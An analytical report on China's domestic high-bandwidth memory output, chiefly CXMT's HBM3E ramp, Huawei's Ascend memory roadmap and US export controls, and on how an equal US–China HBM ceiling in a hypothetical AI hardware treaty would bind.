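# China's domestic high-bandwidth memory and how an equal memory cap would fall on the United States and China

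## High-bandwidth memory and what an equal ceiling on it means

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of eight, twelve or more dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and servers. Advanced AI chips depend on HBM, which sits beside the processor. Two Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the world's supply. Since the end of 2024, the United States has blocked most sales of HBM to Chinese firms, which cannot yet get enough from domestic makers.

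If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI hardware, HBM would be a natural thing to count, since few factories make it and the most capable chips carry a lot of it. The simplest limit would allow each country the same number of gigabytes. Whether that would be fair depends on how much HBM each country already has, how fast each could add more, and what the treaty counts.

### How the memory fits into an AI chip

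An AI chip is sold as a package containing several pieces of silicon. A 2026 analysis of the Chinese chip designer Huawei by the research group Epoch AI describes logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and HBM stacks sitting beside them on an interposer. The interposer is usually a slab of silicon that carries dense copper wiring and computes nothing. Because the distances are so short, it has room for thousands of parallel connections, far more than a circuit board can offer between a processor and conventional memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM this way.

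Inside each stack, fine vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the dies, and a control die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on American export policy, puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip. It also notes that memory makers produce the stacks separately and a packaging firm later joins them to the processor. Until then, the stacks are separate goods that customs officers or treaty inspectors can count.

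AI chips need high-bandwidth memory because language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires reading a lot of data. The processor must read the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers fixed in training, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from everything earlier in the conversation. It does little arithmetic on each byte, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. For a single user, the model can generate tokens no faster than the memory's bandwidth divided by the number of bytes read per token.

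Two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 chip show how memory bandwidth limits the speed at which a model writes. According to Epoch AI, they share the same compute die but have different memory, which moves 4 terabytes per second (TB/s) in one version and 1.6 TB/s in the other. For illustration, if a model's weights and stored context fill 100 GB, and the chip must read all of it for every token, dividing bandwidth by that amount gives at most 40 tokens a second for the faster version and 16 for the slower one. An operator can reduce the effect of this limit by reading the weights once for many users, but the chip must still read each user's stored context separately. Reading a prompt requires less memory bandwidth relative to computation than writing a reply, because the chip processes many tokens at once and does more arithmetic on each byte.

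Memory capacity, which is separate from bandwidth, determines how large a model and how many users' stored context a chip can hold. A ceiling in gigabytes limits capacity and affects bandwidth only indirectly, through the generation of HBM that each side can get.

| Generation | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 16 GB | about 0.4 TB/s |
| HBM3 | 16 to 24 GB | about 0.8 TB/s |
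| HBM3E | 24 to 36 GB | about 1.2 TB/s |
| HBM4 | 36 GB, more in taller stacks | about 2 TB/s |
| HBM4E | 36 GB or more | about 4 TB/s |

These figures are approximate and not precise enough for a treaty annex. The HBM2E row is derived from Huawei's older Ascend 910C, whose eight stacks together hold 128 GB and move 3.2 TB/s. The next three rows are rounded nominal values, which vary by maker and product. The HBM4E row is the least reliable, because makers have only recently begun to send out samples and the bandwidth comes from Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance. The trend is still clear enough. Between HBM2E and HBM4, the capacity of a stack a little more than doubled while its bandwidth rose about fivefold, so a gigabyte of newer memory is worth more than a gigabyte of older memory.

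### Who makes it

SK Hynix of South Korea produced the first HBM chip in 2013, after working on the design with the American chip company AMD. It still leads the market, but by less than before. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and that of the American firm Micron at 18% (rounding brings the total to 101%). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Most of Samsung's gain came from SK Hynix, so the two Korean firms' combined share changed less, from 79% in each of the four preceding quarters to about 83% (derived).

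These are shares of revenue, and a company that sells more of the newest, most expensive generation will have a larger share of revenue than of gigabytes. Multiplying a world total in gigabytes by 18% therefore won't reliably give Micron's output. Still, under any plausible correction, most of the memory in the American fleet comes from Korean companies, unless American buyers' purchases differ greatly from the world's.

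Some HBM work is slowly moving to the United States. Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that SK Hynix is building a $4 billion HBM packaging and research plant in Indiana, with mass production due in the second half of 2029. Until then at least, checking an American total would require Korean shipping records, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would depend heavily on a third country.

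No Chinese company appears in Counterpoint's HBM table. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, took 10% of world DRAM revenue in the same quarter, so it can make ordinary memory in volume. HBM is harder to make. The shortage is bad enough that CXMT plans to start HBM3E production even though most of the output fails, as Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October.

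### The export control of December 2024

China cannot simply import the HBM it lacks. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security placed HBM stacks under export control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), with compliance due by December 31, 2024. The Bureau said it did so because Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM and it wanted to slow China's attempts to make such chips itself.

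The control requires a licence for anything with a "memory bandwidth density", a stack's bandwidth divided by its area, above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack covering 100 square millimetres would exceed that at 200 gigabytes per second, about half the speed of HBM2E in the table above (derived). The Bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It chose density over plain bandwidth so that a chip designer could not escape the control by using more, smaller stacks.

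Exporters need the licence for shipments to China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials apply a presumption of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and a presumption of approval if a foreign company is merely operating there. The rule can govern Korean sales because the Bureau claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. It also restricts some of the machines for making HBM, including those that etch the holes for the vertical wires, so it affects what China can make as well as what it can buy.

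This control does not cover HBM already inside a finished AI chip. The Bureau classifies such a chip by its own performance, under other entries. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this gap in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung stacks to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the memory.

Under a narrow exception for slower stacks, an exporter may send HBM to certain packaging plants, get the finished chips back, and check whether as many stacks return as went out. If the counts differ by more than 1%, the exporter must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and must report it to the Bureau within 60 days if it cannot. Verifying a treaty cap on HBM would require the same kind of bookkeeping on a much larger scale.

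In August 2025, Chinese officials were telling experts in Washington that they hoped for looser HBM restrictions as part of a trade deal, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Malay Mail's *China wants US to ease AI chip restrictions before possible Trump-Xi summit* (2025). Washington instead loosened controls on finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The revision leaves the control on bare HBM stacks unchanged because it applies to a paragraph of the regulations that does not cover them.

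In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the controls again by adding a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that bare HBM is also outside this requirement. The December 2024 restriction on stacks therefore appears to stand in substance. In practice, HBM may now enter China lawfully inside a licensed Nvidia chip, while Huawei still faces a presumption of denial if it tries to buy the same memory for its own chips.

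### What kind of ceiling, and when it binds

No government appears to have proposed an equal national ceiling on HBM, so the definitions below are for a negotiation that has not begun.

Several existing proposals and rules are related to an equal memory cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from outside government, would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computation used to train a model, and would track AI chips to verify the limit. The notes to a draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring HBM production and recognising AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity. At least one draft from outside government already counts accelerator memory. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wanted a moving threshold for the chips that American firms may sell to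 China, with memory bandwidth among its measures. The January 2026 rule sets a ratio between the two countries, under which a seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. This quantity limit is one-sided and was not designed to be equal.

An equal ceiling sets the same number of gigabytes for both countries, as either a stock ceiling or an annual ceiling. A stock ceiling limits all the HBM installed in a country's fleet, meaning all the AI chips that the treaty counts as that country's. An annual ceiling limits only the HBM that a country adds in a year. A freeze at present holdings is not an equal ceiling, because each country's limit is the amount it had on the day of signing. People may well describe a freeze as equal treatment, though, since both countries follow the same rule.

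A ceiling binds a country when the country would otherwise hold or add more than the ceiling allows. Suppose Country A holds 100 units of HBM and would add 50 a year without a ceiling, while Country B holds 10 and would add 5. Neither retires any chips unless the treaty forces it to.

| Rule | Effect on Country A | Effect on Country B | Holdings after five years, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | None | 350 and 35 |
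| Stock ceiling of 40 | Must remove 60 and stop growing | None in the first five years | 40 and 35 |
| Annual ceiling of 20 | Must cut additions from 50 to 20 | None | 200 and 35 |
| Freeze at present holdings | Must stop growing | Must stop growing | 100 and 10 |

Under either equal ceiling, Country B ends up where it would have been without a treaty. The ceilings restrict only Country A, which has to dismantle more than half of what it owns under the stock ceiling. Only the freeze restrains B, but it also preserves A's tenfold lead. Negotiators who agreed on the word "equal" would still have to settle which of these they meant.

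The ceiling's level matters as much as its form. A stock ceiling of 500 would restrain neither country within five years. A ceiling that restrains neither country today may also do so later. If B's additions doubled each year, from 5 to 10 to 20, B would otherwise reach 45 units in the third year, so the ceiling of 40 would restrain it.

The meaning of "otherwise" in the definition also depends on whether export controls stay in place. Suppose B adds only 5 units a year because A prevents other countries from selling to it. The export control then limits B, and the ceiling has no effect. If the treaty set the same ceiling but also lifted the export control, B might buy 30 units in the first year and reach the ceiling. The ceiling would then limit B for the first time, but B would have four times its present supply.

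## Estimating how much HBM CXMT can make

While the export control lasts, how soon an equal ceiling would bind China depends mostly on CXMT, the Chinese company closest to selling HBM in quantity. Its share prospectus does not mention HBM, so anyone setting a ceiling has to estimate CXMT's HBM output from the outside, starting with the size of its factories.

Zhu Yiming, an engineer who had worked in Silicon Valley, launched CXMT in 2016 with the city government of Hefei. Neither had any DRAM technology, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron held most of the patents. CXMT gained access to the technology through Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. A Canadian-owned patent company bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications and in 2019 licensed a large set of them to CXMT, according to the SemiAnalysis study *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang,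 Xie and Patel, 2026). CXMT also hired engineers from Qimonda, from American firms and from Korea, where prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

Hefei paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase, about 80%, and kept paying through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025. State investors still hold more than 30% of the company, and they may want things from it that ordinary shareholders would not.

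Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 wafer starts (silicon wafers entering processing) a month by the end of 2026. They put Micron at about 385,000, SK Hynix at 595,000 and Samsung at 720,000. CXMT would therefore have nearly as much total capacity as Micron, but it is far behind in HBM, of which it sells almost none.

### From HBM2 to HBM3E

According to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025), CXMT was at HBM2 in late 2025, more than two generations behind the leaders. DRAM makers name their manufacturing processes with letters instead of nanometres, and CXMT's best was 1z, three steps behind the newest. Zakaria judged 1z good enough for HBM up to HBM3.

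CXMT's HBM3 took longer than planned. The Korean outlet Digital Today reported that CXMT was sending samples to Huawei and other chip designers and aiming for mass production by the end of 2026. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reported a delay to the second half of 2026. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die HBM3 reliably. They thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip HBM3 and focus on HBM3E, because its customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

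CXMT seems to have done roughly that. At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it with their processors, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026).

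Reuters published the most detailed account on October 28, citing two unnamed people. They said CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese designers of AI chips, and one of the two sources expected limited production to begin within two months. Yields were about 20% to 30%, against around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT had been developing the technology since as early as 2024 and had sent out two versions, a standard design and a later one with changes meant to raise the yield. One of the sources expected the product to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

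The weak test results fit what Zakaria wrote about the 1z process, though no source confirms which process CXMT uses for its HBM3E. Given these results, a treaty that capped memory in gigabytes would limit CXMT's HBM3E and noticeably faster Korean memory equally, gigabyte for gigabyte.

Little has changed since October. On November 25, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026), dated December 7, describes limited production as under way, but it names no source and its yield figures are the same as Reuters'. Until better evidence appears, the safest reading is that CXMT is at or near the start of limited production.

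### The formula

Usable HBM, meaning the gigabytes left after all manufacturing losses, is the product of five numbers:

**usable HBM = HBM wafer starts × dies per wafer × front-end yield × gigabytes per die × back-end yield**

Front-end yield is the share of dies that work after the factory processes the wafer. Back-end yield is the share of stacks that work after assembly. It is low at CXMT because one bad die or bond can ruin a whole stack. Multiplying the two yields gives the overall yield.

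Wang and colleagues supply three of the five inputs. They estimate that CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and forecast 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. They model a front-end yield of 35% and a back-end yield of 70% for eight-die HBM3, which gives an overall yield of about 25%.

Industry specifications are enough to estimate the gigabytes per die. An eight-die HBM3E stack built from 24-gigabit dies holds 24 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, so each die contributes 3 GB. If CXMT used 16-gigabit dies instead, each would contribute 2 GB.

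A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. We assume that CXMT's HBM die covers between 100 and 120 square millimetres. Allowing for incomplete dies around the edge, a wafer then holds roughly 530 to 640 whole dies (derived). The calculations below use 550. Measuring a die from a single CXMT stack could improve this estimate.

One wafer therefore yields roughly 404 GB of HBM (derived), enough for four of the 96 GB chips that Huawei plans to build with domestic HBM. About 192 of the wafer's 550 dies work (35%), which make 24 stacks of eight. About 17 of those stacks work (70%), and each holds 24 GB. At SK Hynix's reported 70% overall yield, the same wafer would give 1,155 GB.

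Reuters' yield range of 20% to 30% is centred on the 25% that Wang and colleagues model, and would give 330 to 495 GB per wafer (derived). The agreement is weaker than it looks because Wang and colleagues were modelling HBM3 and expected taller stacks to have lower yields. Reuters' sources also did not say which stages of production their figure covers. If it covers only the front end, a back-end yield of 70% would reduce the overall yield to between 14% and 21% (derived).

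Each stack also has a control die at the bottom, usually called the base die, which memory makers generally produced on their own DRAM lines before HBM4. If the 30,000 HBM wafers include those used for base dies, output is up to about a tenth lower than the formula gives (derived).

### From wafers to a year's output

Multiplying 30,000 wafers a month by twelve months and by 404 GB per wafer gives 146 million GB for 2026, which is more than three times too high even if every input is right.

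The first mistake is to treat 30,000 as CXMT's average rate for the year. Epoch AI reads the SemiAnalysis figures as year-end rates, so 30,000 is the rate CXMT would reach in December, and the average over a year of fast growth is much lower. The second is to ignore the time between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip, for which Epoch AI allows five months. The chips finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was making far less than the December rate.

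The table applies both corrections. It assumes that HBM wafer starts rise from zero at the end of 2024, in a straight line between the year-end figures, and that yields do not improve. The last column delays the same growth by six months. All outputs are derived.

| Year | HBM wafer starts a month at year-end | Output if the year-end rate held all year | Output with growth and delay | The same, six months late |
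|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 146 million GB | 43 million GB | 14 million GB |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 267 million GB | 156 million GB | 95 million GB |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 485 million GB | 293 million GB | 217 million GB |

The timing error shrinks as CXMT's percentage growth slows. It inflates the 2026 estimate by a factor of 3.4 but the 2028 estimate by only about 1.7. The error therefore matters much more for a cap meant to bind in the next year or two than for one meant to bind at the end of the decade.

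Higher yields would raise every figure in proportion. If CXMT's overall yield reached 50% by 2028, the 293 million GB would become about 600 million GB with no extra wafers.

### Checking the result

As a check, Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, to supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, in a version with 96 GB each. That comes to about 23 million GB (derived).

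The 23 million GB is only Huawei's share. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. These assumptions imply that CXMT would make about 27 million GB, and the two companies together about 30 million (derived). Using 23 million as China's total output would therefore understate it by more than a fifth.

The table's 43 million GB for CXMT is still nearly 60% above 27 million. Timing explains part of the difference, since Epoch AI's two corrections reduce 2026 output by a factor of four instead of 3.4, which would bring 43 million down to 36 million. Packaging losses may explain another part. For Huawei's earlier chips, Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the memory is lost when a packaging firm joins the stacks to the processor. The same loss here would reduce 36 million to 29 million, and the remaining difference is well within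 the uncertainty about die size.

This reconciliation is only slightly reassuring, because it is easy to find adjustments that close a gap when the answer is already known. A more serious problem is that both calculations start from the same SemiAnalysis wafer figures. Their agreement shows that the arithmetic is sound, but it is not independent evidence that CXMT is starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month.

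News from the autumn suggests both may be too high for 2026. CXMT's 27 million GB would be more than 1.1 million stacks of 24 GB (derived). That is hard to reconcile with Downing's finding in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume, or with Reuters' sources, who were still waiting for limited production to begin. CXMT could have been quietly supplying HBM3 to Huawei, whose announced in-house memory has no named manufacturer. Without evidence of that, 23 million GB for Huawei is better treated as a high estimate for 2026 than a central one, and the 14 million GB in the last column is at least as plausible for CXMT.

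A rougher check is possible for 2028. To test the effect of smuggling, Epoch AI supposes that Huawei acquires ten times its domestic supply of HBM for that year, and estimates that this would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. That implies a domestic supply of at least 267 million GB (derived). Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's output in 2028 and, again, all of XMC's, so CXMT would be making at least 355 million GB. The table has 293 million GB at present yields, which is reasonably close given that Epoch AI expects yields to improve by then.

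### Samples, mass production and the 20% figure

Press reports use "production" for several different stages, which makes CXMT's progress look both faster and more erratic than it probably is. A company first sends samples to customers. It may then begin risk production, in which it runs wafers before it has finished proving that the process works. It then moves to limited production for paying customers, and finally to volume production. In August The Information described small quantities of HBM3E, which Tom's Hardware identified as risk production. Two months later Reuters reported that CXMT was planning to start production, which is consistent with the earlier report if Reuters meant a different stage.

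If CXMT starts its first commercial HBM3E wafers in December 2026, a five-month delay would put the first finished AI chips in about May 2027 (derived). Even if production is reported as starting in 2026, Chinese data centres would have none of CXMT's HBM3E to use that year, apart from test units.

A more persistent error is to overstate the share of its capacity that CXMT gives to HBM. Digital Today, citing Tom's Hardware and others, reported that the company would switch 60,000 of its 300,000 wafers a month, or 20%, to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, about 9% of a larger total. Putting 60,000 into the formula and multiplying by twelve gives 291 million GB a year, nearly seven times the corrected figure for 2026 (derived).

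The lower share is more believable. Digital Today's own article reports that the three big memory makers allocate 18% to 28% of their DRAM capacity to HBM, and those companies have sold HBM in bulk for years. CXMT earned about 99% of its 2025 revenue from ordinary memory. To reach the higher share, it would have had to match the leaders' allocation within a year, for a product it could not yet make reliably. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 20% only in 2028. Digital Today also noted that the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes had called mass production of HBM3 in 2026 unlikely.

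The SemiAnalysis figure also has a weakness, because Wang and colleagues inferred the allocation partly from CXMT's filings, which describe sales and contain almost nothing about HBM. The figure is a careful outside guess, and a treaty would need to replace it with inspection of the production lines.

### Why CXMT earns more from ordinary memory

CXMT has little commercial reason to rush into making HBM. According to Wang and colleagues, a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a comparable wafer of HBM. HBM must therefore sell for more than three times as much per gigabyte to earn the same revenue per wafer, and CXMT must also pay for stacking (derived).

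Ordinary DRAM has been exceptionally profitable in 2026. The boom in AI data centres has caused a worldwide memory shortage, and CXMT's average price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to March 2026, more than quadrupling overall (derived). CXMT's operating margin in the first quarter was about 70%, even though its newest ordinary memory costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals'. CXMT gives up that margin on every wafer it moves to HBM, and three-quarters of the HBM it makes fails.

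This largely explains why the prospectus for CXMT's listing on the Shanghai stock exchange includes no project for HBM. The company planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, with 20.5 billion for production lines and DRAM upgrades and 9 billion for research. CXMT may also have left HBM out because it depends on foreign equipment and American officials watch it closely, so it gains nothing by publicizing its plans for the product that Washington most wants to keep from China. This second reason is an inference. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar motive behind CXMT's ownership structure, which lets the company state that nobody controls it.

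The missing project is weaker evidence about CXMT's future HBM output than it may seem, because upgraded DRAM lines can make dies for HBM as well as for laptops. CXMT also hardly needs to raise money on the stock market for this, since EconoTimes puts its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at 269 billion yuan, about nine times what it planned to raise. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang 2026, DigiTimes) makes the same point, that profits from ordinary memory give the company more to spend on HBM.

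The Chinese state could change the company's priorities. It wants domestic AI chips, HBM supply limits how many can be made, and state investors hold a large part of CXMT. Wang and colleagues expect state pressure to push HBM up to 55,000 and then 100,000 wafers a month. Their forecast therefore depends as much on Beijing's policy as on CXMT's engineering. If the government settled for less HBM, the 2028 row of the table would be too high even with perfect yields.

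Prices could also lead CXMT to shift production from DRAM to HBM without a government order. Reuters' sources said that HBM bought through unofficial channels in China can cost several times more, and Reuters had reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%. Buyers this short of HBM might pay CXMT enough to make up for the lost DRAM sales. A fall in ordinary memory prices would also make the shift more attractive.

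CXMT can shift wafers to HBM much faster than it can build a new factory. Moving another tenth of its 350,000 monthly wafers to HBM would more than double its HBM wafer starts (derived), if it had the equipment to drill and stack the extra dies. Negotiators who look only at HBM lines would miss this potential capacity.

### XMC, YMTC, JHICC and SwaySure

Four other Chinese names come up in forecasts, and none of them is likely to change the totals before about 2028.

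XMC, in Wuhan, is the closest to becoming a significant producer. It belongs to Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, which would be about 3,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 (derived). In October 2025 Tom's Hardware relayed a report that YMTC was preparing to make DRAM and exploring a partnership with CXMT on HBM. YMTC's experience bonding wafers together to make flash memory would be useful in such a partnership.

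JHICC, in Jinjiang, and SwaySure, in Shenzhen, have more factory space than they use. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, expects JHICC to receive equipment for its first 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. SwaySure has finished a factory with room for 140,000 wafers a month. Citrini puts YMTC and XMC at about 50,000 DRAM wafers a month.

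All of these figures are for DRAM in general. A newcomer must first make ordinary DRAM well, then HBM dies, then stacks, and CXMT needed most of a decade to reach HBM dies. According to Citrini, the Chinese government is trying to shorten this process by pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with JHICC, SwaySure and XMC. Sharing would reduce CXMT's domestic lead, but it could make Chinese output in 2030 considerably larger and would spread production over more sites for an inspector to visit.

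Citrini's Chinese total excludes the memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. A treaty would have to specify whether "Chinese production" means production in China or production by Chinese companies.

### Forecasts to 2030

The forecasts diverge after 2028. Citrini expects China's total DRAM capacity to reach 1.41 million wafer starts a month in 2030, with 950,000 at CXMT, 200,000 at YMTC and XMC, 140,000 at SwaySure and 120,000 at JHICC. Epoch AI also considers a deliberately optimistic scenario of 2 million. To estimate how much DRAM capacity would go to HBM, it extends the trend in the SemiAnalysis figures, which would raise HBM's share of CXMT's capacity from about 9% in 2026 to 32% in 2030. It uses 30% for China as a whole.

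The table converts these wafer figures to gigabytes, again assuming 550 dies per wafer and 3 GB per die. The first row is a low case in which CXMT reaches the 100,000 wafers forecast for 2028 and then stops expanding. All the outputs are calculated yearly rates at the end of 2030, so production over the 2030 calendar year would be lower.

| Case for the end of 2030 | HBM wafer starts a month | Yearly rate at 25% overall yield | Yearly rate at 50% overall yield |
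|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT stops at its 2028 level | 100,000 | 0.5 billion GB | 1.0 billion GB |
| CXMT at 950,000 DRAM wafers, 32% for HBM | 304,000 | 1.5 billion GB | 3.0 billion GB |
| China at 1.41 million, 30% for HBM | 423,000 | 2.1 billion GB | 4.2 billion GB |
| China at 2 million, 30% for HBM | 600,000 | 2.9 billion GB | 5.9 billion GB |

The highest figure is about twelve times the lowest, but it is still less than a sixth of the roughly 37.5 billion GB of HBM that Citrini expects the world to make in 2030.

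Which row is closest to the truth depends a good deal on the supply of immersion lithography scanners, which DRAM factories need to print fine patterns on the wafer and which China cannot yet make in quantity. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, could cut off sales of the advanced ones to some Chinese firms. Citrini expects the Chinese toolmaker SMEE to reach volume production of its own scanners around the turn of 2027, and thinks that scanners will no longer limit Chinese memory makers after 2028. Tom's Hardware, reporting the forecast, was sceptical, noting that neither SMEE nor its domestic rival SiCarrier had delivered a commercial immersion scanner. It did not expect Chinese tools to produce much DRAM before the early 2030s. That later date seems more likely, given how long even established toolmakers need to raise their output. If the MATCH Act also passed, the newer companies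 would probably be the first to fall short of their 2030 totals, since most of their factories still have to be equipped.

CXMT is also limited in the kind of HBM it can make. Zakaria expects the company to manage two more process generations with older lithography, much as Micron did, and then to struggle without the extreme ultraviolet machines that export controls prevent it from buying. Citrini forecasts that CXMT will run 150,000 wafers a month in 2030 on the process at which Zakaria expects it to stall. Zakaria thinks CXMT could make a slower HBM4 but will find HBM4E difficult, partly because HBM4E's base die requires advanced logic manufacturing that China lacks.

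## Judging Huawei's announced in-house memory

Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use its own HBM. If a factory other than CXMT's or XMC's makes this memory, China has more HBM than the estimates for those two companies suggest. If CXMT makes it, the estimates already include it, and adding it separately would count the same dies twice.

### The roadmap

In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced two memories for a single compute die, the Ascend 950. The cheaper memory, HiBL 1.0, goes into a chip called the 950PR. The faster one, HiZQ 2.0, goes into the 950DT and provides 144 GB and 4 TB/s. Huawei presented the two together, for different kinds of work, though their version numbers look like successive generations. Xu gave no capacity or speed for HiBL 1.0, but Epoch AI lists the 950PR at 128 GB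 and 1.6 TB/s.

Xu also promised an Ascend 960 with twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of the 950DT. That would be 288 GB and 8 TB/s, but Wccftech's *Huawei showcases its highly competitive AI chip roadmap* lists 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s. The higher bandwidth is probably Huawei's own figure, because Xu planned to give the Ascend 970 at least 1.5 times the 960's bandwidth, and 1.5 times 9.6 TB/s is exactly the 14.4 TB/s that Epoch AI lists for the 970.

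In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two versions and moved both launches earlier, the 960DT's by three quarters. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the new dates. The table uses the 960's earlier specifications for the 960DT, the version meant for training.

| Chip and memory | Capacity and bandwidth | Planned date | Status in December 2026 | Source |
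|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | Early 2026 | In mass production since early 2026 | Xu; Epoch AI |
| Ascend 950DT, HiZQ 2.0 | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | Late 2026 | Due this quarter; volume production unconfirmed | Xu; Epoch AI |
| Ascend 960DT, memory unnamed | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s | Late 2027, now early 2027 | Announced, not launched | Xu; Wccftech; AsiaOne |
| Ascend 970, memory unnamed | Capacity not given, 14.4 TB/s | Late 2028 | Planned | Xu; Epoch AI |

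The 288 GB figure may already be out of date. 杨 (2026) reported from the launch, in *2026华为全联接大会*, that Huawei's new 960 system has 4,096 chips and up to 1 petabyte of HBM. That is 244 to 256 GB per chip, depending on how Huawei defines a petabyte (derived). At 288 GB per chip, the system would hold about 1.18 petabytes, which Huawei could have rounded down to 1, but companies seldom round down their own specifications.

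An earlier launch date is also weak evidence of how much Huawei can supply. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up.

### Who designs the memory, who makes it and how much exists

According to *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, the Ascend 950 series already carries self-developed HBM. Huawei has claimed only that it designed this memory, though a reader could easily conclude that it also made the memory and that there is plenty of it.

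Huawei calls both memories proprietary but has not said which parts it designed. It may have designed the DRAM dies, or only the control die, connections or packaging around another company's DRAM.

Huawei has not named a manufacturer for the DRAM either. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in house HBM* raised doubts about the supply chain at the time, and warned that yields and bandwidth could hold Huawei back if it relied on Chinese factories. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT uses HBM from CXMT and XMC, plus some smuggled memory. Huawei has used foreign parts before. A teardown of its previous chip, the 910C, found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and logic dies made in Taiwan.

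The 960DT may continue that pattern. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers the chip would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The report cites unnamed sources and gives no shipment volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with export rules.

The chip's specifications are consistent with the report. Eight standard 36 GB HBM3E stacks hold 288 GB and provide about 9.6 TB/s, at about 1.2 TB/s each (derived). CXMT's HBM3E samples performed more like HBM3, and eight stacks at HBM3 speed would provide only about 6.4 TB/s (derived). If customers can supply Korean stacks, the 960DT must accept standard HBM, so it does not depend on a special Huawei memory (inference).

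A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Eight units at that price would cost $32,000, well above the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an entire 950DT. Smuggled memory could therefore supply some customers, but equipping a national fleet with it would be expensive.

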